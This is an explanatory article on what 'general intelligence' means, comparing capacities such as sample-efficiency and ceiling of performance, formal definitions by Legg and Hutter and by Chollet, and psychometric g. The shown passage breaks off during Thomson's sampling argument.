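# What "general intelligence" can mean: task breadth, sample-efficiency, ceiling of performance, verbal learning and choice of representation

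## Five capacities behind one phrase

General intelligence usually means whatever explains good performance across many different tasks. Psychologists use the term for differences between people, and often tie it to Spearman's *g*, a statistic that summarises how strongly scores on different tests correlate. Biologists use it for differences between species. Most AI researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system with general intelligence at about the human level or above, though their definitions differ.

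In all these fields, people use the phrase to explain why a person outperforms a chimpanzee or one AI system outperforms another. On its own, attributing the result to greater general intelligence adds little to the observation. Suppose two people start work in the same accounts office and one is plainly better after a month. She may have used the software in an earlier job, need fewer corrections before she gets an entry right, or have read the manual. Each cause supports a different forecast. A head start with the software will matter less as her colleague gains practice, and it will be useless if the firm moves both of them to the warehouse, but an ability to learn from few corrections may well survive the move. Saying that she is more intelligent supports neither forecast unless we also say which capacity differs.

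At least five capacities can stand behind the phrase: task breadth, sample-efficiency, ceiling of performance, verbal learning and choice of representation.

### Definitions and measures

Task breadth is the share of a stated set of tasks that a system performs above a stated level. On a list of 100 household repairs, a handyman might do 80 acceptably but only 5 to a professional standard, while a plumber might do 20, all to a professional standard. The handyman is broader at the lower level and the plumber at the higher one. A list of 100 plumbing jobs would favour the plumber at either level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI exists, objects to performance-based definitions because a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and the party making the claim usually picks the set. Some schemes therefore score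 breadth and level separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades performance against human levels but has only two grades of breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that breadth comes in more than two degrees, and proposed five.

Sample-efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a stated level, counted in examples, trials or actions. If one learner driver passes the test after 20 lessons and another after 60, the first is more sample-efficient, regardless of how well each eventually drives. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle tests for AI systems, defines AGI by this capacity, as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

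The ceiling of performance is the level at which a learner stops improving, however much more experience it gets. Two runners may train equally hard for ten years and settle at 35 and 45 minutes over ten kilometres. Humans as a species also have a ceiling in chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is weak compared with the best programs, and that a program stronger than Carlsen is no longer hard to write.

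Verbal learning means gaining a skill or fact from what others say or write, instead of from examples or trial and error. A newcomer to a card game can play legally from the first hand after hearing the rules, but may need an evening to work them out just by watching. An experimenter can measure this capacity by giving instructions to only one of two groups and comparing their scores before either has practised.

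Choice of representation is the capacity to find for oneself a way of describing a problem that makes it easier to solve. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the example of Alice and Beth, who move to a new town. Alice memorises separate routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth learns the map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been and plan around rush-hour traffic. This capacity is the hardest of the five to measure, because a score on familiar routes does not show which woman knows the map. A tester has to close a road or name a new destination and see who still performs well. Another measure is the share of people who find the helpful description without a hint.

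### Two learners and one curve

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of experience. Psychologists and engineers fit various formulas to such curves. One of the simplest is

p(n) = c(1 − e^(−n/t)),

where p is the score after n trials, c is the ceiling and t is the learning time. After t trials the learner has covered about 63% of the distance from zero to the ceiling. The formula has a simple interpretation, which *Playing off the curve*, a study of chess ratings, illustrates: in each period the learner gains the same share of whatever it has not yet gained. A player who starts at 1,000 rating points, will end at 1,500 and closes 20% of the gap each year gains 100 points in the first year and 80 in the second.

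For example, two learners might practise a task scored from 0 to 100. Learner A has a ceiling of 70 and a learning time of 10 trials, while learner B has a ceiling of 95 and a learning time of 1,000 trials. After 10 trials, A scores 44 and B scores 1. After 1,000 trials, A has long since levelled off at 70 and B has reached 60. B overtakes A near trial 1,335 and scores 90 after 3,000 trials. An observer who reads the scores correctly at trial 10 will call A the more intelligent, and one who does so at trial 3,000 will choose B.

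Counting the trials needed to reach a given score does not settle whether A or B learns faster either, because the answer depends on the score chosen. A reaches 40 points in 9 trials and B in 547, but only B ever reaches 80 points, after 1,846 trials.

Crossings like this are common among real learning algorithms. The most convincing evidence in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, comes from a comparison of two standard methods: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the decision tree, a more complex model that sorts examples by a series of questions. Their curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the decision tree ahead on large ones. The review adds that a crossing can appear only in very large samples, so 15 may be an undercount.

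Crossings also make it harder to choose among many learners. Engineers often do this by successive halving, in which they train all the candidates on a little data, discard the worse half, and give the rest more data. This procedure would discard learner B in the first round. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which presents a large database of learning curves, reports that successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best learner when the curves rarely crossed, but did so less reliably when they crossed often. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) recommends comparing two learners by at least two numbers, the error at a given amount of data and the rate at which more data would change it.

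### What a learner brings to the test

The formula starts both learners at zero, but real learners seldom start there. A prior is knowledge or bias that a learner already has when a test begins. Suppose B did 3,000 trials in private before the tester arrived. The tester would see a score of 90 on the first recorded trial and hardly any change over the next ten, and might conclude that B had mastered the task almost immediately. ARC Prize criticises skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can use unlimited priors or unlimited training data to "buy" a level of skill for a system, which hides how well the system generalises by itself.

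People also gain skill this way over generations. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan observes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that high-school students now pass calculus classes, which almost no one could have done a few hundred years ago. He attributes this to accumulated knowledge and changes in what schools teach, rather than to today's students being more intelligent than the adults of the past.

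Experience is harder to count for language models because they learn in two ways. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text by adjusting the numerical weights that store what it has learned. Later, in use, it can pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its input without any change to those weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A model therefore has one learning curve over its pretraining text and another over the examples in a single input. It may have learned a task from three examples if we count only the input, but if we also count pretraining, it needed a large share of the written record as well. Either count is valid, but a comparison with a human learner has to use the same one for both. If it includes pretraining, it also has to include the person's schooling and perhaps evolutionary history.

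### How instruction and representation move the curve

Verbal instruction can act as a prior acquired just before the first trial. Suppose B hears an explanation worth 50 points, then practises with the same ceiling and learning time as before. B now leads A for the first 12 trials, A leads from the 13th until about trial 588, and B leads after that. On this curve, the explanation is equivalent to 747 trials of practice, so the final crossing comes 747 trials sooner. Its effect then fades because B approaches 95 with or without the explanation.

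A better representation changes the shape of the learning curve. If B finds a description of the task that cuts its learning time from 1,000 trials to 100, it overtakes A near trial 134. A new description might instead raise a ceiling. If A's ceiling rose to 98 while its learning time stayed at 10 trials, B would never catch up.

| Trials | A | B | B with instruction worth 50 points | B with learning time cut to 100 |
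|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 44 | 1 | 50 | 9 |
| 100 | 70 | 9 | 54 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 60 | 78 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 90 | 93 | 95 |

Some evidence suggests that instruction acts like a head start, at least on very simple tasks. In *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions* (Van Maanen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 100 students pressed a left or right key for each of a set of pictures. In half of the blocks, they first saw which key went with each picture, and in the other half they had to learn this from feedback. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to the response times. In blocks with 8 or 16 pictures, instruction reduced the gap between a student's initial and final speeds. It had no clear effect on the rate of learning, and there was evidence against any effect on final speed. A second experiment, run online with 104 usable participants, did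 not reproduce the head start in the fitted curves, although the instructed group responded faster in the first ten repetitions. The researchers caution that instruction may have longer-lasting effects on complex skills.

The evidence on choice of representation is less direct. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 learning curves from people who had each completed an online brain-training exercise at least 500 times. A chain of separate curves fitted most individuals better than one smooth curve. Performance dropped at 78% of the joins between curves, but in more than 80% of cases the new curve overtook the old one's projected path within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy interpret the joins as changes of strategy, in which people give up a familiar method and do worse for a while before they do better. They inferred this from the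 shape of the curves, without observing anyone's strategy. If they are right, a flat stretch is poor evidence of a learner's ceiling, because it may only show the limit of the current method.

### Learning and doing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a coarser division, between learning and competence, that cuts across much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argues that people call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and a senior expert intelligent because the expert can solve difficult problems. One could in principle switch off learning in the expert's brain and leave the expertise intact. Learning and competence are therefore "dissociable components of intelligence", and machine learning routinely separates them, since developers first train a system and then apply it. His later essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* gives the example of a skilled adult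 with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories but keeps old skills. On a learning curve, competence is the height at the time of the test, and the capacity to learn determines how the curve can continue.

The online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* would reserve the word "intelligence" for the capacity to learn and call the rest skill or expertise. It also notes that the two are closely correlated in the human mind but need not be in other systems. Because of this correlation, a university can use exam results, which show what applicants can already do, to judge their capacity to learn. The same inference about an AI system can't rely on this correlation.

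In-context learning blurs the division somewhat, because a model with frozen weights can still take on a new task. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, doubts that the system itself is adapting, because someone still has to choose the prompt, which is another setting that engineers tune by hand. In Kriuk's words, "the human has been moved, not removed." This objection is strong when people rewrite a prompt twenty times until it works, but much weaker when the model gets the same plain instructions as a human novice.

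Goldfeder and colleagues use the same distinction to sort the popular definitions of AGI into those based on what a system can learn and those based on what it can do, and they favor the former. A definition based on learning has an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas one based on doing needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks. The If Anyone Builds It page similarly advises judging generality by how much something learns, not how much it knows. This is reasonable but incomplete, because learners A and B differ in how fast and how far they learn, and "how much it learns" doesn't settle which of them is more general.

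### General and human-level

"General" and "human-level" describe different properties, roughly the range of tasks a mind can do and how well it does them. Writers often treat them as one, understandably, because humans are the only clear example of a mind that can learn engineering, law and music without an instinct for any of them. But evolution gave humans both a widely applicable ability to learn and a stock of specialised abilities, such as walking, throwing and guessing what other people intend. A mind with only the ability to learn might pick up a great many subjects and be worse than a person at every one. It would be general but below human level, though this argument does not establish that anyone could build it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is an existing example of the reverse, since it was far above human level at Go but could learn nothing about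 the world beyond the board.

Some definitions deliberately tie the two together. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) states that it concerns human-level AI and gives each broad mental ability a weight of 10%, while granting that other weightings could be reasonable. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" doesn't set a standard, because nobody has settled which tasks to include, how to combine abilities into one level, or what time and tools to allow. It also argues that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks.

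Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that humans are general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Much of this disagreement is about which tasks to count. Human breadth is both close to zero across all computable problems and far greater than any other animal's across the tasks that people, animals and machines have actually tried to do.

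### Other capacities, and the links among the five

The five capacities are not a complete list. They leave out speed, because the curve counts trials, not hours. If A takes an hour over each trial and B takes a second, B passes trial 1,335 after about 22 minutes, before A has finished its first, so the curves no longer cross when plotted against clock time. Memory matters too, since a learner may reach 90 and be back at 30 a month later. Reliability also matters, because an average of 70 could come from consistently middling work or from a mix of perfect answers and very bad ones, and an employer would value the two very differently.

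The five capacities partly depend on one another. A learner who reads the manual will look sample-efficient if the tester counts trials but not the words read. A better representation shortens learning time or raises the ceiling of performance, so a measurement of either may reflect the learner's representation. Quick learners will also score well on task breadth if the test allows practice between tasks. To isolate one capacity, an experimenter has to hold the others fixed, for instance by giving the learners being compared the same instructions and practice before counting trials.

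## Formal definitions and what each one rewards

A formal definition of intelligence has to specify which tasks count, how much each counts and what doing well means. It therefore shows more clearly than an informal one which of the five capacities earn a high score. The best-known formal definition measures reward. Later ones measure how efficiently a system learns or the difficulty of the problems it can solve.

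### Reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing keys. An environment is whatever responds to the actions, such as a maze or a game of chess. In each cycle it sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The formula is

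Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ is the agent's score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment over its lifetime. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while an irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

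Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they see a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who reads 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Under this weighting, an agent that expects the simpler pattern does better on average.

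The score rewards task breadth, but almost only among simple environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would score very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed, and usually repeats the action that has worked best. However, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. An environment resembling a profession would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could fail in all such environments and lose hardly any of its score.

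V adds up rewards from the first action onwards, so it combines sample-efficiency and the ceiling of performance in one number. Legg and Hutter illustrate this difficulty with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up near cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it has 936 to the quick agent's 900 or so.

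Engineers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but the rate then determines which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition with no such setting, so they capped each environment's total reward at 1. How much early and late rewards count then depends on the environment. One of their examples gives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The rewards after the tenth cycle add up to about 0.001, so an agent that needs ten cycles to discover the rule has missed nearly all the reward. Another environment might give up to 0.001 in each of 1,000 cycles, which would suit a slow learner with a high ceiling. Υ adds the results from all these environments together, so the score doesn't show how fast an agent learned or how well it eventually performed.

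The total also doesn't show how an agent's performance varies between tasks. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns 0.8 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. An all-rounder that earns 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 also scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40.

Verbal learning plays almost no part in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They considered having the tester explain the goal in words, but decided that this assumes too much of the agent, since explanation does not work well even on a dog or a cat. The ability to learn from words can therefore raise the score only in environments whose observations include useful text.

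### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K depends on the reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine alters a complexity by at most the length of the translator. That difference matters little for many purposes, but the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a translator of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

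A different machine might need 3, 2 and 1 bits to describe the three environments in the example. The specialist would then score 0.10, and the all-rounder would still score 0.40. On a machine that needs 1, 4 and 5 bits, the specialist would score higher, 0.40 to 0.25.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how far such reversals can go, using a version of the score that discounts later rewards. One of their proofs uses an environment in which a particular first action brings zero reward forever and any other first action brings full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, an agent that starts with the bad action scores at most 0.001, however well it does in every other environment, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The low-scoring agent could even be AIXI,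 a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that achieves the highest possible score when it is scored on its own reference machine. Conversely, for any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. In 2010, Müller compared machines by how easily they simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over all of them, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to admit only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. For now, a Legg-Hutter ranking depends on a decision about which environments count as simple, much as the ranking in an ordinary test depends on who picked the questions.

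The same paper shows that a program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing a table of what AIXI would do after every possible history of the first k steps. The table would be enormous, and all the intelligence would have gone into compiling it, but neither lowers the program's score.

### Efficiency at acquiring skill

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can "buy" skill with priors or data, a complaint ARC Prize repeats, and sets out to exclude this kind of success. For example, a program might store many situations from a video game, each with a good response, and meet any new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. If the game can generate unlimited practice data, its developers can store enough situations for the program to play well. More data will improve its play without making it any better at handling situations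 unlike those it has stored.

Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play in the strategy game Dota 2. It beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions within days found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skill. For a fixed standard of skill, the formula is

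I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)].

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ is the level of skill at which a task counts as solved, and ω is the value that the tester places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback that the learner goes through in training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the learner reaches θ, so unreliable learners lose credit.
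- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the learner already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training, relative to the size of the solution.
- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing when one puts together the learner's initial state and the simplest program that handles all the training cases.

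A task has generalization difficulty (GD) when the shortest rule that fits the training cases fails on the test. Suppose the training cases are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". If the test point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. If the short rule had also worked on the test point, GD would be zero and the learner would get no credit for the task.

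For example, on a single task with ω and θ equal to 1 and a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.5, a learner with priors (P) of 0.1 that needs experience of 0.4 scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. A learner with the same priors that needs experience of 0.9, because it has to see much of the information more than once, scores 0.5. If a developer builds almost the whole solution into a system, P approaches 1 and GD approaches 0, so the system's score approaches 0 even though it performs perfectly.

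This version of the formula ignores the ceiling of performance, since a learner gets no credit for going beyond θ. Chollet does this deliberately because he thinks efficiency cannot be compared between systems that end up at very different levels. The choice of θ can still decide the result. In the previous section, learner A reaches 60 points after 20 trials and learner B after 999, so with θ at 60, A looks far more intelligent if we take trials as a rough measure of experience. With θ at 80, A scores nothing because it levels off at 70. Chollet also gives a second version, which replaces θ with the highest level that each learner can reach. This version counts the ceiling but multiplies it by efficiency, so it again combines the two in one score.

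The formula largely leaves out verbal learning because it measures experience as information, and an explanation is information like any other. A sentence that conveys 40% of a solution adds 0.4 to E, and so does a set of examples that conveys the same 40%, provided the learner absorbs both equally well. In daily life, being told something is useful largely because one sentence can replace hundreds of trials, but a count of information does not include this saving. Chollet also recommends that tests avoid language and learned symbols such as arrows, so that nobody benefits from acquired knowledge, and his ARC puzzles avoid both.

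Task breadth affects the score through the choice of tasks. Because the formula takes an average, a system that learns one kind of puzzle very efficiently could outscore one that learns a thousand kinds slightly less efficiently, if the tester judged each only on the tasks it can learn. Chollet avoids this by comparing systems only on tasks that all of them can learn. This makes the efficiency comparison fair, but leaves differences in breadth out of the score.

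P, E and GD all depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and like K, they vary with the reference machine. Chollet presents the formula mainly as a guide to research and test design.

### Success against difficulty

Another pair of measures, capability and generality, leaves learning aside and describes what an agent can already do. They start from a graph of the share of problems that the agent solves, ψ(h), at each level of difficulty h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. To find the spread, S, one first multiplies each difficulty by the success rate there and adds up the results, which gives M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh. Then

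S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality = 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. An agent that solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5 and an M of 12.5. Its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. An agent that solves half the problems at every level also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25, its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. An agent that fails every problem up to 5 and solves every harder one also has a capability of 5, but its spread is about 7.1.

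On this definition, an agent with modest ability can be completely general if it solves every problem up to a modest level of difficulty. Low generality is harder to interpret. The agent that solves half of everything could be a specialist that solves all the verbal problems and none of the numerical ones, or an erratic agent that solves each kind of problem half the time. Its spread is 5 in both cases, so the measure combines task breadth with reliability.

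Capability and generality can both be measured for a single agent, whereas factor analysis, the method behind *g*, needs a population. To compare different tests, researchers rescale generality to run from −1 to +1, with 0 for an agent that does equally well at every difficulty. Among 496 people who attempted 23 perceptual mazes, average generality was 0.31, and about 13% fell below zero because they failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Capability and generality were almost unrelated in this group, with a correlation of 0.03. Another 48 people, who completed series of letters, averaged 0.45 for generality. Two simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions had very high capability on the same series but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and missed easy series of other kinds.

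In a test of object recognition, people had higher capability and generality than macaques and six neural networks. But the images covered only a narrow range of difficulty, which could by itself make capability and generality rise together. Ten rats that had to pick out a new odour from among those they had smelled before showed little generality, because their success hardly depended on how many odours they had to remember. This fits poorly with the usual view of the task as a test of memory capacity, which predicts near-perfect performance up to some number of odours and a sharp fall after it.

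Across these and other tests, people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, although the AI systems were more general on one set of reinforcement-learning tasks. The comparisons date from 2021 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about current AI systems. The results also depend on how the tester measures difficulty. One comparison covered 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into three species. When flowers were rated as more difficult if many similar flowers belonged to other species, a neural network was the most capable program. When difficulty was the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a linear discriminant, which is a much simpler method, was the most capable.

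None of the definitions has a term for choice of representation, which can affect the scores only through its results.

| | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Capability and generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task breadth | Counted, mostly for simple environments | Set in advance by the choice of tasks | Counted, but merged with reliability |
| Sample-efficiency | Merged with final level | Counted, in units of information | Ignored |
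| Ceiling of performance | Merged with speed of learning | Ignored above the threshold, or merged with efficiency | Ignored, since capability is the level at the time of the test |
| Verbal learning | Counted only where useful text appears | Treated like any other information | Ignored |
| Choice of representation | Only through reward | Only through efficiency | Only through success |

### The no-free-lunch theorem

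Every definition so far involves a decision about tasks, whether as a reference machine, a set of values ω or a measure of difficulty. The no-free-lunch theorem, published by Wolpert and Macready in 1997, helps explain why. It states that any two optimization algorithms (methods that search for the best solution to a problem) perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the last. There are eight possible strings. After any given pair of digits, the last is 0 in one string and 1 in another, so every prediction rule is right for exactly four of the eight strings, whether the rule is "repeat the previous digit", "switch" or "always say 1".

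The result depends on giving all eight strings equal weight. If only 000 and 111 ever occur, "repeat the previous digit" is always right and "switch" is always wrong. Chollet likewise argues that real tasks are far from an even sample of all possible problems, because the laws of physics give our universe a particular structure. The Legg-Hutter weighting also breaks the equal-weight assumption by favouring simple environments, so some agents can score higher than others. The theorem rules out a method that beats the rest without any assumptions about its problems, but how many real tasks one method can handle well depends on how much structure those tasks share.

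### Is human intelligence specialised?

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem in their case against AGI as a goal. They rephrase it in terms of resources. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a more focused system will beat it. This is a separate argument, and it works only if effort spent on one task does little for the others. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a common structure, but add that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity and make its performance worse. They predict that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry will be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist such as AlphaFold, unless it contains a specialist part of its own.

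They apply similar reasoning to people, arguing that evolution shaped us for survival in the physical world and that we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot see what we are unable to do. Chollet offers better evidence for this. People shown a small number of points on a flat surface quickly find something close to the shortest route through all of them. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are formally almost the same, but only the first resembles finding one's way around. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

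Chollet nevertheless draws a milder conclusion, using an analogy with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the African savanna but can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, though they would not survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, human minds can play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, which are far from the problems they evolved to solve, but they cannot do everything. He calls such intelligence general in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reject limited generality as a contradiction in terms.

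Their own main example, chess, fits Chollet's account better than theirs. Programs easily beat Magnus Carlsen, which shows that the human ceiling in chess is low, but a low ceiling is compatible with great breadth. People can also learn chess though they did not evolve specifically to play it, which counts against the claim that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

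In a December 2025 post on X, Hassabis told Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, that this view confuses general with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in the Legg-Hutter sense, means performing well across all computable environments, whereas Hassabis claims only that a brain could eventually learn any computable task. The distinction is sound, but the ability to learn anything eventually is easy to achieve with unlimited resources. Legg and Hutter observe that a system could eventually solve a problem by trying a vast number of solutions, which might not take much intelligence. A program that did so would be general by Hassabis's definition, so that definition cannot explain why people outperform chimpanzees.

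The reply from Goldfeder and colleagues appeals to the limits of real brains, but it has the opposite weakness. Every finite system has limits, so these limits do not distinguish people from chimpanzees either. A useful answer would have to compare performance on a stated range of tasks after a realistic amount of experience, and neither side offers that comparison.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task that humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. The proposal favours specialisation but still demands a lot of breadth, although the system only has to be able to learn each task, not master all of them at once. They consider SAI closest to Chollet's definition, but they drop the word "general" and object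 to using humans as the benchmark, even though their own definition sets its threshold at human performance.

That passing mark means that speed cannot be the whole measure. A system that needed ten years per task to overtake the best humans would qualify, but one that came just short of them at every task after an afternoon's training would not. It also matters whether speed is counted in time or in experience. A program that plays thousands of games an hour against itself may improve quickly while using far more experience than any person, so it could do well on SAI's measure and badly on Chollet's. Goldfeder and colleagues speak of minimising adaptation time and cite self-play with approval, which suggests that they mean elapsed time. They also leave open which tasks outside the human range are useful, because they say their argument does not depend on it. Any actual measurement would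 depend on it, because a system may adapt quickly to one set of useful tasks and slowly to another.

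## Test batteries: task breadth and the general factor

A tester measures task breadth by counting the tasks a system passes, and an average score can hide this count. Suppose system C scores 95 on six tasks out of ten and 10 on the other four, while system D scores 61 on all ten. Both average 61, but at a pass level of 80, C passes six tasks and D passes none. The difference between the systems would matter a lot to anyone who needed one of C's four weak tasks done.

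The count also has a weakness, because it depends on how finely the tester divides the work. If the tester splits each of the four tasks that C fails into three parts, and C fails every part, its score falls from 6 out of 10 to 6 out of 18, although its abilities haven't changed.

### Frameworks that grade breadth

The scheme by Morris and colleagues avoids a single average, but it has only two grades of breadth, so a system that passes 30 tasks out of 100 must share a grade with either a system that passes one task or a system that passes them all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five grades allow finer distinctions, but two systems just on either side of a boundary will still look more different than they are.

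*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose range and level of mental abilities at least match those of a well-educated adult. Its ten equally weighted areas of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the number of broad abilities in the theory at about 16, so a list of ten involves some choice.

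The total is an average, so it has the same weakness as the average in the example. If C's and D's scores were for these ten areas, both would get 61%. A system with no ability in one area, such as memory, would lose only 10 points, though it might be useless in most jobs. A tester who wanted to penalise gaps could use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. D would still get 61%, but C would fall to 39%, and a zero in any area would bring the total to zero. The choice between the two averages depends on how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which differs from job to job.

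### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists have long given people batteries of tests, usually to look for patterns in how people differ. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one cognitive test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, contributed to performance on all the tests. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures. In human samples, two cognitive tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion.

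Factor analysis, which grew out of this work, starts from a table of correlations between every pair of tests. The analyst then looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce these correlations. If one factor is enough, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should therefore correlate at 0.48.

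Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. It treats all variation as shared, whereas factor analysis leaves room for errors peculiar to one test. If a battery has k tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component captures a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first component captures 55% of the variance. If the tests are uncorrelated, it still captures 10% with ten tests and 25% with four, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component usually captures 40% to 60% in human samples.

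The case for *g* as a summary is strong. Versions of *g* from independently constructed test batteries correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts school achievement and job performance. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical regularity, which he calls psychometric *g*, from psychological *g*, a single capacity inside each person that causes the regularity. One can accept psychometric *g* while doubting that psychological *g* exists.

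### Thomson's alternative

Godfrey Thomson gave a reason for such doubt in 1916. He showed that tests can correlate positively even when no capacity is common to all of them, provided they draw on overlapping sets of smaller capacities.

Suppose the mind has 100 components, which might be bits of knowledge or simple mental operations. People vary in how much they have of each, and how much someone has of one doesn't predict how much they have of another. Each test score is the sum of 60 components picked at random. A component in one test has a 60% chance of being in a second test, so the two tests share about 36 components. If all components vary equally, the correlation between the two scores is the number of shared components divided by the number in each test, or about 36/60 = 0.6.

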